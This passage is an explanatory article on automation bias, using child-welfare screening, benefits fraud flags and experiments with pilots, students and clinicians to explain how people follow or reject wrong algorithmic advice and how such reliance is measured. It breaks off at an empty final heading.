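# Automation bias in semi-automated decisions: why officials follow wrong algorithmic recommendations

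## What semi-automated decisions and automation bias are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's output more than its accuracy and the other available information justify. Psychologists first described it in pilots, but it is now also a concern in hospitals, courts, government offices and anywhere else people make semi-automated decisions. In these decisions, software supplies a recommendation, a score or an alert, and a person formally decides. In the most direct form of the bias, an official follows a wrong recommendation even though information in the file would have exposed the mistake. Officials also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that would have helped them.

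The child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handles decisions of this kind every day. When a caller reports that a child may be suffering neglect, a call screener goes over the details with the caller, checks them against official records, adds the other people in the household, and runs a program that the county has used since 2016. The program displays a whole number from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the program estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from the home within two years. The screener now has the caller's account, the family's history and the number, and must either send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out").

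### How much the software decides

An office can use the same score in several ways. Allegheny does not fully automate the decision. If it did, the program might open an investigation at 18 and close the report at 17 without anyone reading the file first.

A binding default keeps a person in the process but fills in the answer beforehand. In the early years of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a removal score of 18 or more marked a report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Despite the name, the flag was a default action that obliged neither the screener nor the supervisor, according to a footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The county now sets defaults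 at both ends of the scale. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the form is preset to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the form is preset to screen out. Supervisors can change either setting and regularly do.

A recommendation names an action and leaves the choice open. The screen might read "investigate", with two buttons underneath that each take one click.

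Sometimes officials see only a score, with no recommended action. Allegheny's screeners see one, such as a 14, whenever neither protocol applies. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces a similar display from another county. It shows scores of 16, 15 and 17 for three children in one report, with the 17 displayed prominently at the top left. A chart shows the share of children at each score who went into foster care within two years. The worker still has to decide whether 17 is high, but the display's designers have already chosen to lead with the highest score, which makes the family look more dangerous than leading with the average would.

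An agency can truthfully say that a person makes the decision whether the algorithm produces a binding default, a recommendation or only a score, but the three differ in how hard it is to disagree. A screener can hardly disobey a score of 14, because no rule specifies what a 14 requires, and for the same reason an observer can hardly tell whether she followed it. Disagreeing with a recommendation takes a click and perhaps causes some unease. To disagree with a binding default, she has to persuade a supervisor, in an office that makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

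### Errors, complacency, trust and reliance

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias for policymakers as over-relying on an automated system. Whether someone over-relies on a decision aid (the software that supplies the recommendation, score or alert) should be judged by how often the aid is right and what else the person knows or could easily find out. For example, a clerk who accepts the output of a very accurate aid does not over-rely on it if the case file holds no other information.

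A benefits office might use software that compares claims with tax records and flags applicants who seem to have hidden income. Suppose it flags a woman whose file contains a letter from her employer showing that the income belongs to a colleague with the same name. A caseworker makes an error of commission by stopping her payments without opening the file, or by reading the letter and stopping them anyway because they trust the software more. The definition in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, covers both following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information and following it despite information that contradicts it.

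An error of omission occurs when an official misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, an applicant gives one rent on page two of a claim and a different rent on page five, and the software does not flag the discrepancy. The caseworker, who read every page before the office bought the software, sees no flag and approves the claim without reading further.

Automation complacency has more to do with monitoring an automated system than with making decisions. Suppose the same software renews simple claims overnight, and a team leader must check a sample each morning. After a quiet year she signs the sheet without looking at the sample, and when the link to the tax records breaks, she doesn't notice for weeks. The best-known cases come from transport. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours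 and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In the benefits office, the team leader's failure to check the sample is complacency, and each faulty claim that gets through because no flag appeared is an error of omission.

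*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Each can occur without the other. A caseworker may think the flagging software is poor and follow it anyway because his manager counts overrides, the decisions that depart from the recommendation. A call screener may believe that a risk score of 17 is accurate and still close the report because an investigator visited the family recently. De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that risk is only one of the things a screener has to weigh. Nobody at the hotline expects screeners to follow the score every time, so a low rate of agreement there need not mean distrust.

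### From control rooms to public offices

Concern about this problem predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching may have become inexperienced. The operator is also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Keeping a log does not guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

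The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She called this an impossible task. The computer weighs more factors, and faster, than anyone could retrace in real time, so the operator can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgment was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear how the operator should decide which results to accept.

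The argument applies only partly to the hotline. Allegheny bought its tool because screeners could not make efficient use of all the records available on each family, so a screener cannot redo the program's work by hand to see whether a score of 17 should have been 12. But the score comes from administrative records, and she has also heard the caller. A person's ability to correct a decision aid depends a good deal on whether she has information of her own. An office that takes that information away, for example by showing her only what the software has already used, puts her back in the position of Bainbridge's operator.

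Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, traces the concept to them. In their account, people use automated cues as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Bainbridge's operator fails because the task exceeds what a person can do, whereas the pilot Mosier and Skitka had in mind could look at the gauges but does not. Only the pilot's failure is properly a bias, and a reminder to look at the gauges may help the pilot but cannot help the operator. Skitka's NASA report explains that the aviation industry had automated flight systems to reduce human error, and that the aids were generally accurate but created opportunities for new kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then studied the idea in the laboratory, using a deliberately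 imperfect aid, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term misuse for over-reliance on automation and disuse for its neglect or under-use. They used abuse for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people left in the process. In the benefits office, a manager who abolishes the telephone interview because the software does not need it commits abuse in this sense. This leads to misuse because the caseworkers then have nothing to check a flag against.

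They held that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which accumulate easily. Suppose 10 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent, and the software catches all ten while wrongly flagging one honest claim in a hundred. About 100 of its 110 flags are then false. A caseworker who opens ten flagged files in a row and finds nothing may stop opening them, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of all claims correctly. The designers considered the error rate but overlooked how rare fraud is. People may also reject automation outright. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

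Algorithm aversion, a narrower idea than disuse, means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. De-Arteaga and her co-authors associate it especially with people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake. An official who assigns job-seekers to training courses might see that the software's forecast was badly wrong for one person and go back to her own hunches, which are wrong more often. The caseworker who ignores a stream of false fraud alarms is not clearly averse in this sense, because his time may be better spent on other files.

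The concept spread from aviation to medicine, where the person using the system usually has their own opinion. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, on which *Stuck on Suggestions* draws, singled out cases in which a clinician has the right answer but changes it after seeing wrong advice. The patient may then undergo a needless and invasive test. Researchers in public administration took up the idea later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* applied it to the Allegheny hotline in 2020, and by 2022 the phrase "automation bias" had appeared in the title of an article on public-sector decision-making.

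De-Arteaga and her co-authors observe that research on automation bias developed around diagnosis, where someone can find out the answer, such as whether an engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion developed mostly around prediction, such as whether a student will do well or a defendant will miss a court date. Public agencies often ask software for predictions, and officials must then decide before the outcome is known.

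### Why a wrong decision does not prove a bias

Researchers often define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how studies measure both, gives these definitions. They are based on outcomes, so they are easy to apply once the correct answer is known, but they have a serious flaw.

Suppose a screener working alone would decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, a decision aid would decide 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would both be right in 72 cases, both be wrong in 2, and disagree in 26. The aid would be right in 18 of those 26 and the screener in 8. If nothing in the files helps her tell the 18 from the 8, she does best by always siding with the aid, which reduces her mistakes from 20 to 10. In eight of those ten, she gives up a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation,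 and someone who read only those eight files would see a clear case of automation bias.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the outcome-based definition can contradict itself. When a person with an aid does worse than the aid alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. Yet most of her mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which the same definition labels over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first judgment and the aid's recommendation, and who follows the judgment or the recommendation, whichever has the better expected result. The person over-relies if, in cases where she and the aid disagree, she sides with the aid more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

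In the example, the screener who always sides with the aid does not over-rely on it, because the ideal decision-maker would do the same. If the caller's account had plainly shown the error in five of the eight cases where the aid was wrong, the ideal decision-maker would have kept her own judgment in those five and sided with the aid in the other 21. A screener who still followed the aid all 26 times would be over-relying on it, even though she acted exactly as before, because she could have known it was wrong in those five cases. Over-reliance would account for five of her eight mistakes, and she could not have avoided the other three.

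The standard is demanding because the ideal decision-maker takes in everything without time or effort, while each check takes a real screener minutes that another family may need. It also doesn't settle what counts as a "wrong" recommendation when the software makes predictions. If a score corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of removal, six in ten children with that score will stay at home, and the score will have been accurate for all of them. An investigator who finds nothing at one of those homes has therefore not exposed an error in the software. A score based on another family's records does contain an error, and a screener might catch it.

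## How undue deference is measured

Researchers who test decision aids in experiments usually know which recommendations are wrong, because they either planted the errors or have the correct answers. They can then sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) names the four possible results for decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan.

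| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence (right decision) | Wrong override (wrong decision) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong adherence (wrong decision) | Correct override (right decision) |

The bottom left cell includes errors of commission, but also cases in which a caseworker checks the file, finds no problem and follows a wrong flag. Algorithm aversion adds to the wrong overrides in the top right cell.

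### Which cases to count

The same decisions could be reported as several different rates of automation bias, depending on which errors and cases are counted. In the earlier example of the screener and her aid, the aid is wrong in ten of 100 cases, and her own first judgment is right in eight of those ten. Suppose she gives up three of the eight. In the remaining two of the ten, she made the same mistake as the aid, so she follows wrong advice five times. That is 5 per cent of all cases but 50 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The three correct judgments she gave up are just under 4 per cent of her 80 correct first judgments, but 37.5 per cent of the eight that the aid contradicted.

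The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* used the widest denominator, all aided estimates. Its 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7 per cent, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. But participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times in all, and the AI was right in the other 29, so more than half of these changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The rate would also be much higher as a share of the cases in which a correct participant received wrong advice. If there had been 100 such cases, for instance, it would be 38 per cent.

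*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how often radiologists were right when the advice was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent of those 12 mammograms correctly, and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. The inexperienced readers were therefore wrong in about 80 per cent of the cases with wrong advice, but these errors amount to only about 19 per cent of all 50 mammograms.

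*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Those cases include all the ones in which no AI disputed the team's answer. The rate rose above 10 per cent when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### What people would have done without the aid

Some people who give the aid's wrong answer would have given it anyway, so researchers need to know how people do without the aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that the student should not prescribe. For three patients, the software raised an alert about that medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe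 one. For the last three, there were no alerts. The students could look up any medicine in a built-in reference, and the researchers told them to double-check the alerts.

The students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3 per cent of the scenarios with a false alert but in only 7.4 per cent of those without alerts, so the false alerts account for most of the errors of commission. The faulty software accounts for a smaller share of the errors of omission. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8 per cent of the scenarios where the software had missed it, but they also missed it in 49.1 per cent of the scenarios with no alerts. Only the difference, 28.7 percentage points, is an effect of the software, so the 77.8 per cent figure alone would overstate the students' over-reliance.

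In the mammography study, inexperienced readers scored 79.7 per cent when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. That gap also combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. If the readers would have scored 60 per cent alone, wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20.

Researchers can also use each person as her own control by recording her judgment before showing her the advice. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 did this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then counts only cases in which either the first judgment or the advice was right, but not both. A person over-relies if she abandons a right answer for wrong advice. The other possible outcomes are keeping a right answer, accepting a correction and refusing one. A caseworker who made the same mistake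 before she saw the wrong flag does not count as over-relying, although she would appear under wrong adherence in the table above.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this method differs from practice in many workplaces, which never ask for a separate first judgment, and that people may cling to a first judgment once they have given it. A pathologist may also give a different estimate when looking at the same image two weeks later, even without AI. The pathology experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens, so some of its 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI.

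### When the advice is a number

A risk score alone gives an official nothing to accept or reject, so researchers measure how far it moves her own estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a screener first rates a family 8 on a scale of 1 to 20, then sees the algorithm's score of 16 and changes her rating to 14. She has moved 6 of the 8 points towards the score, so the weight she gave it is (14 − 8) / (16 − 8) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the score, and 1 means that she adopted it. If she reacts against the score and drops to 4, the weight is −0.5. If her first rating was already 16, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

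*Stuck on Suggestions* uses a variant that divides the distance a screener moved by that distance plus the distance still separating her from the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. If the advice is 16, a screener who drops from 8 to 4 gets 0.25, the same as one who rises from 8 to 10.

Neither version shows whether she should have moved that far. If her errors and the software's are independent, and neither tends to run high or low, the weight on the software's estimate that minimizes expected squared error is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. For two equally accurate sources, that weight is 0.5. If her typical error is twice the software's, her variance is four times as large and the best weight is 0.8, so the screener at 0.75 has moved slightly too little. The formula fails when she and the software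 use the same records, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

People generally move less than this. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an average of about 0.3 from research on advice-taking, and 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI.

### When review improves on the tool

No single rate of agreement with an algorithm's recommendations can serve as the correct one, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on one. The rate is still a tempting measure of oversight because an agency can calculate it without knowing which recommendations were right.

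If a tool is right in 90 per cent of 1,000 cases, an office that always follows it makes 100 errors. A careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 900 correct outputs leaves 40 errors and adds 18, for a total of 58. A second reviewer catches just as many errors but wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the correct outputs. He adds 90 errors, for a total of 130, which is more than the office would make by always following the tool. The last row of the table shows a reviewer who overrides 78 cases, as many as the first reviewer, but picks them at random.

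| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors added | Total errors | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Careful | 60 | 18 | 58 | 92.2% |
| Overrides too freely | 60 | 90 | 130 | 85% |
| Overrides at random | about 8 | about 70 | about 162 | 92.2% |

The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. Let r be the tool's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. In N cases the tool makes (1 − r)N errors, and she removes (1 − r)dN of them. The tool is right in the other rN cases, and she spoils rwN of those. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

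(1 − r) × d > r × w

In the example, both reviewers correct the tool's errors in 6 per cent of all cases (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). The careful reviewer wrongly overrides the tool in 1.8 per cent of all cases, and the one who overrides too freely does so in 9 per cent. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors breaks even if she wrongly overrides about 6.7 per cent of the correct outputs. If the tool were right 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, she would break even at about 0.6 per cent, so reviewers of a more accurate tool have to be much more selective about overriding it.

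Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same condition differently: the final accuracy exceeds the tool's accuracy only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. They also show that the agreement rate is a poor guide to accuracy. If a tool is right in seven of ten cases and a person follows it in seven, she may make four, six, eight or ten correct decisions, depending on which three recommendations she overrides.

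A high agreement rate therefore does not prove automation bias. A low rate can occur even when oversight is poor, and a low enough rate proves that the reviewer adds more errors than she corrects. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer agrees with it in fewer than 80 per cent of cases, she overrides it more than 20 times in every 100, and at most ten of those overrides can be correct.

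The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which an agency may not want. If each of the 60 errors that the second reviewer caught would have left a child in danger, and each of the 90 he added led to a needless visit, the office might well accept the extra visits to protect the children. The rule also assumes only two options. With three or more, someone can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong answer.

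### When deference counts as a bias

Researchers also disagree about what to compare a person's deference with. One standard is how well she would have done alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls a user over-reliant when she trusts an AI that performs worse than that. An office can apply this standard to single cases or to a whole caseload, and the results may differ. If the students in the prescribing experiment used software that was right in nine scenarios out of ten, and responded to right and wrong alerts as they did in the study, they would miss the dangerous medicine in about 15 per cent of scenarios, against 49 per cent unaided. They would withhold the safe one in about 11 per cent, against 7 per cent. They would do better overall with the software, even though it would mislead them in many individual cases.

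A stricter standard, used by Guo and colleagues, compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all the information available. Their method separates how often a person follows the aid from whether she follows it in the right cases. In the earlier example, the ideal decision-maker overrides the aid only in the five cases where the caller's account exposes its error, and gets 95 of the 100 cases right. A screener who always follows the aid gets 90 right. Guo and colleagues call her shortfall of five reliance loss, because it comes from following the aid too often. Another screener overrides the aid five times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but only in cases where the aid was right, so she gets 85 right. By their definition she does not over-rely on the aid, and telling her to trust it less would not help. Her whole shortfall of ten is discrimination loss,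 which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

The screener who always follows the aid is not biased overall by the first standard, because she does better than she would alone, but she is biased by the second. The second standard fits the definition of automation bias used here more closely, though it requires someone to establish what she could have learned from the files.

A third standard is whether the official would have deferred as much to equally good advice from a person. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *What is Human in Judgment?*, giving West Point cadets advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. This standard is the only one of the three that isolates the effect of the advice coming from a machine, but it cannot show whether the deference was excessive. An official who gives software a weight of 0.45 and an equally accurate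 colleague 0.3 favours the software, but she still relies on it too little if the best weight is 0.5. By the same standard, an official who follows software and colleagues equally blindly shows no automation bias.

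## How people come to follow wrong automated advice

A caseworker might stop a woman's payments because software wrongly flagged her for fraud, even though a letter from her employer in the file contradicts the flag. He may not have opened the file, he may have read the letter without taking it in, or he may have understood it but trusted the software more. All three are counted the same way in an error rate, but they call for different remedies. Showing the letter next to the flag would probably help a caseworker who seldom opens files, but would do little for one who has read the letter and disbelieves it.

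In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define weak automation bias as following software without consulting accessible evidence against its recommendation, and strong automation bias as knowing of that evidence and following the software anyway. They see the weak form as resembling negligence and the strong form as deferring to the software as an authority. People who look at the evidence but take none of it in do not fit neatly into either category, and experiments suggest that they are fairly common.

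### A simulator in which the gauges were always right

Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment that she published in 1999 with Mosier and Burdick. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, and a separate reset button if three gauges entered their red zones at once. They had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. Half the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

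Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission). Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine (23.1 per cent) followed all six and one followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

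The participants thought the aid made mistakes. In a questionnaire after the flights, they estimated on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed wrong instructions when gauges they knew to be right contradicted the aid.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article by Skitka and colleagues reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of all 100 events. If anything, the totals understate the aid's benefit, because they add up only if the unaided students received full marks for the six events where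 the aid gave wrong instructions. Unaided students could hardly fail those events, since they had no instruction to follow.

Students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult. Looking away from the gauges therefore had no measurable benefit, though it might have been reasonable if the aid had let them concentrate on the joystick.

Students who made more errors of commission were more likely to believe that the aid improved their accuracy (a correlation of 0.59) and to agree that it let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and the map (0.66). For errors of omission, both correlations were 0.44. Skitka's explanation draws on research into social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In one experiment she cites, groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors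 as people working alone. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), she also mentions that people like short cuts, and the article suggests that a computer can fill the role of a team member the others rely on.

The report contradicts itself on whether students who thought the aid reliable made more errors or fewer. Its table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of omission (−0.35) and commission (−0.44), so those who thought it reliable made more. Skitka concludes the opposite in the commentary, apparently by mistaking estimates of the aid's mistakes for estimates of its reliability. The table is easier to believe because it agrees with the other correlations. But it doesn't show that confidence in the aid caused the errors, because the students gave their estimates after flying. A student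 who follows a false instruction without checking never learns that it was false, and so ends up thinking the aid is rarely wrong.

### Both sources on the same page

The simulator recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked, so it could not show whether they had missed the gauges or had seen them and believed the aid instead. Skitka therefore ran three studies with written scenarios that showed the reader both sources.

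In the aircraft scenario, the pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students said which engine they would shut down 18 times. Each time, the researchers told them how often the computer and the gauges were right (50, 80 or 90 per cent) and whether an airport was near. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. Because each source was more reliable equally often, a student who cared only about reliability would average about zero.

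| Scenario | Students | What the computer and gauges disagree about | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | Which of two engines to shut down | 0.01 |
| Car | 69 | Whether to stop because of an engine fault | −0.01 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | Whether to shut down the reactor | 0.04 |

None of the averages shows a preference for the computer. When one source in the aircraft scenario was more reliable, most students followed it, whichever it was. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had cut their analysis short by acting before checking the gauges. She reasoned that if they habitually discounted gauges in favour of computers, they should have done the same on paper.

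The argument works by elimination and leaves some possibilities open. An average near zero can result from opposite preferences that cancel out. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, so one group of students followed the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices and another in about six. The scenarios also told students exactly how reliable each source was. An official who wrongly believes that her software is right 99 per cent of the time may discount a letter because of that belief, even if she has no preference for computers as such. A study that gives participants the true figure cannot detect this. This objection is weaker for the simulator, where students knew that the gauges were never wrong. Failure to check remains the most natural explanation there.

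### When acting feels safer than waiting

The monitoring aid in the simulator always recommended that students act, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. Some of the errors might therefore have come from a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice. The car and nuclear scenarios tested this by varying which source recommended action.

In the car scenario, half the students read that the computer had warned of an engine fault while the gauges looked normal, and half read the reverse. When the car was in a safe neighbourhood, students tended to stop if either source indicated a fault, even when that source was the less reliable one. They did not have this tendency in an unsafe neighbourhood, where stopping was also dangerous.

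In the nuclear scenario, inaction was the dangerous choice. Students shut the reactor down in about 68 per cent of choices when the computer recommended it (converted from an average score of 0.36) and 69 per cent when the gauges indicated it (converted from −0.38). They were even more likely to do so if a mistake could release radioactivity.

Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it looks like ordinary prudence. Suppose the computer is right 80 per cent of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90 per cent of the time and show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, its probability is now

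(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the probability beforehand was only 10 per cent, it is now about 5 per cent. The gauges are probably right in both cases, but a supervisor could reasonably cut off a town's electricity for a few hours to avoid a 5 per cent chance of releasing radioactivity.

Caution of this kind may explain some of the 3.92 errors in the simulator, since pressing a button unnecessarily mattered little. It cannot explain all of them, because students also followed instructions to press the wrong button when three gauges had gone into the red, a situation in which they had practised pressing reset. Both responses involved pressing a button, so a preference for acting gave them no reason to follow the aid.

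In a public office, the same preference would make some wrong recommendations easier to follow than others. A call screener who is unsure about a family may follow a falsely high score and send an investigator, because a needless visit seems better than leaving a child in danger. She has no comparable reason to follow a falsely low score and close a report. Skitka tested students rather than officials, and she recommended repeating the work in a more realistic setting.

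### Looking without taking in

If people follow wrong advice because they don't check the readings behind it, those who do check should not follow it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could test this because their simulator hid each reading until a participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. The computer logged which readings each participant had opened before accepting the aid's advice.

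In their first experiment, 56 engineering students were in charge of the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The students spent a day learning to diagnose its faults and passed a test. Forty-two then worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault, and some versions also recommended or carried out the repair. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

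Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students who had no aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and the other 11 had opened all of them.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error took longer than usual, while those who missed it took about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who missed it were still going through the checks they had learned but no longer paying attention to the results.

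Timing alone is weak evidence for this, so the researchers ran a second experiment, in which another 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected its wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. Only 11 students accepted the diagnosis this time. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling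 what they had checked.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who made the error had opened all the necessary readings, which is a serious problem for the view that people go wrong only because they don't look. Why these students still made the error is less clear, because the researchers questioned only five of them. The three who reported a normal nitrogen flow may have ignored the number, misread it because they expected a normal one, or misremembered it after settling on a diagnosis. In any of these cases, a record that someone opened a file is poor evidence that they checked it. In the first experiment, a supervisor relying on such a log would have judged 11 of the 18 students who made the error to be careful.

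In the second experiment, half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Among the students who worked longest with the aid, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings when it was right, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. The trust of those who had seen it fail partly recovered as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. A person's reported trust in an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how thoroughly she checks it.

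### Seeing the conflict and discounting it

Only one of the 11 students in the second Berlin experiment knowingly disregarded the contrary evidence. The design made this unlikely, since the readings clearly contradicted the aid and the students knew how to interpret them. Evidence in a case file is rarely that clear, so someone reading it could more easily decide that the software must be right.

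Jovchevski and colleagues think such cases occur, and give the pathology experiment with 38 reversals as an example. The example is unconvincing because, after the two-week gap, the pathologists may have adopted the AI's figure without forming their own estimate that day, in which case they had no conflict to resolve.

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants studied another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice on whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to refuse, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44 per cent when they received advice to cooperate that they believed came from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when the researchers attributed it to an expert. These participants had already stated a contrary judgment, so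 they had not simply failed to look at the evidence. But the experiment involved a game between strangers, and advice can be a good reason to change one's mind.

People can also notice that a system is unreliable and still follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues recount how US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Unlike a caseworker who has the employer's letter, the operators did not necessarily have evidence that the system was wrong in the specific case they were deciding.

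An anonymous reviewer objected to Jovchevski and colleagues that it may be rational for a person who lacks confidence in her own judgment to defer to a system with a good record. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is probably creditworthy. The applicant's income varies for legitimate reasons. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer knows that its training data contained too few people with irregular work. The officer follows the rating anyway because the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased despite the officer's low confidence.

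The example works because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. The AI's good overall record does not remove that doubt, since it comes mostly from applicants with regular incomes. Whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted should not matter, because the officer ignores the same warning either way. Without that reason for doubt, he might do best to side with the AI, like the screener in the earlier example.

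### Pilots and a false fire alert

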